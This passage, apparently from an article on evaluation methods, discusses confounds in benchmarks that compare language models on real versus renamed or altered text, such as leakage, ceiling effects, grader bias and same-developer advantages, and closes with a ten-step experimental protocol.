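| Ceiling effect | Nearly perfect scores leave little room for a difference | Hides it | Add harder questions and compare error rates |
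| Related models | The model that wrote the test, or one like it, also takes it | Either | Rebuild a sample with another developer's model |

Leakage will probably become more common as models improve, because a model that knows more facts can identify a subject from fewer clues, though this trend has not been measured. The near-zero closed-book scores in SynthWorlds are only partly reassuring, because a question contains far fewer clues than the pages. Gu and colleagues removed the pages that GPT-5-mini recognised, but a newer model might recognise some of the rest. At the original rate of about 1.2 cents per request, repeating the check on all 6,290 remaining pages would cost around $76.

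The effect of leakage depends on what the researchers changed. SynthWorlds preserves durations, so a model that identifies the real subject can rely on the ones it remembers. MemoReason changes many durations, so the model can't rely on memory in the same way, and leakage could lower the renamed score and inflate the gap. Leakage should also raise the shortcut rate in MemoReason, which would make the leakage easier to detect.

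Changing a text can remove useful cues or make it less coherent, and these effects are hard to separate from the effect of memory. For example, a real name such as "Hugo Award for Best Novel" describes a thing as well as identifying it. An equally descriptive invented name would keep the description but remove the link to memorised facts. Clues to the original answer that remain in altered text can also raise the memorization ratio.

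Part of MemoReason's gap could come from abstention, if models reply "Cannot be determined" too readily when a question uses an unfamiliar name such as Velanthor. This would fit the activation patterns for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found. Counting how many of the errors on answerable questions are such replies would show how much they contribute to the gap.

Ceiling effects can change how results compare. When given all the needed pages, both models scored higher on renamed text than on the original. GPT-5-mini's shortfall from a perfect F1 score fell from 11.9 points to 9.9, or by 17%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 26.4 to 17.2, or by 35%. The gain for gpt-oss-120b is more than four times as large in points but only about twice as large in relative terms. Reporting both measures keeps a strong model from seeming unaffected just because it made few errors to begin with.

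In SynthWorlds, GPT-5-mini wrote the articles and questions, removed the pages that it could identify and was also one of the four models tested. It had the highest scores in both worlds when it received all the pages. It may be the best of the four models, but it may also find its own prose easier to read. That advantage would mostly cancel out of the gap between the worlds, though it would still distort a ranking of models. The filter does not treat the models equally, because it removed the subjects that GPT-5-mini recognised and left those that only other models would recognise.

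MemoReason has a milder version of this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted its questions and invented names, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer, ranked first. Tighidet and colleagues point out that people reviewed the material and that the checks for accepting names didn't depend on the model. Those checks can't rule out that the names or phrasing suit Claude models. But Sonnet's gap of 3.37 points was close to that of the two gpt-oss models, so there is no sign that the invented names gave it a special advantage.

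Grading can also favour one version. A language model that grades answers may recognise another name for a real person but cannot do this for an invented one, which would inflate the gap. MemoReason's grader agreed with a person on all 200 answers in a trial, and Tighidet and colleagues infer that it accepts at least 98.2% of right answers and rejects at least 98.2% of wrong ones. But the first rate depends only on the right answers among the 200, and the second only on the wrong ones. If half of the answers were right, the lower limit for each rate would be 96.4%. An undetected error of 2 or 3% that affected only one version could produce or conceal most of the overall gap, so researchers should check the grader on real and renamed answers separately.

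### A protocol for a sound experiment

1. Decide whether to measure reading, which calls for renamed text, or the choice between text and memory, which calls for altered text. Using both on the same items shows whether a failure comes from reading or from conflict.
2. Write new passages from a list of facts, so that no model has memorised the wording. Write half of them with real names first and half with invented names first, then convert each to the other version.
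3. Keep the questions, the order of information and the difficulty of any calculations the same. Make several renamed copies with different styles of name, and match the number of tokens where possible.
4. Ask people who don't know the subjects to answer both versions. If they also do worse on the renamed text, part of the model's gap probably comes from the text itself.
5. Ask every question closed-book, with a prompt that permits answers from memory. Then compare the gap on questions the model can answer this way with the gap on those it can't.
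6. Give the full renamed passages to the strongest available model and ask it to identify the real subjects. Repeat this when a stronger model appears, and remove both versions of any passage that it recognises.
7. Test the model with and without irrelevant passages, and with and without an instruction to use only the text.
8. Record right answers, real-world answers, abstentions and other errors separately, and include some questions that the text can't answer. Accept all the valid names of real entities.
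9. Inspect some of the written reasoning as well as the final answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends judging whether each step is valid and whether the answer really depends on it. People should do at least part of this work, because the language models that Khouja and colleagues tried as checkers both missed faulty steps and objected to sound ones.
10. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole passages, and use enough of them. With 100 passages, MemoReason's overall gap for gpt-oss-20b had a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Halving that would take about 400 passages, and making more renamed copies of the same 100 would be a poor substitute.
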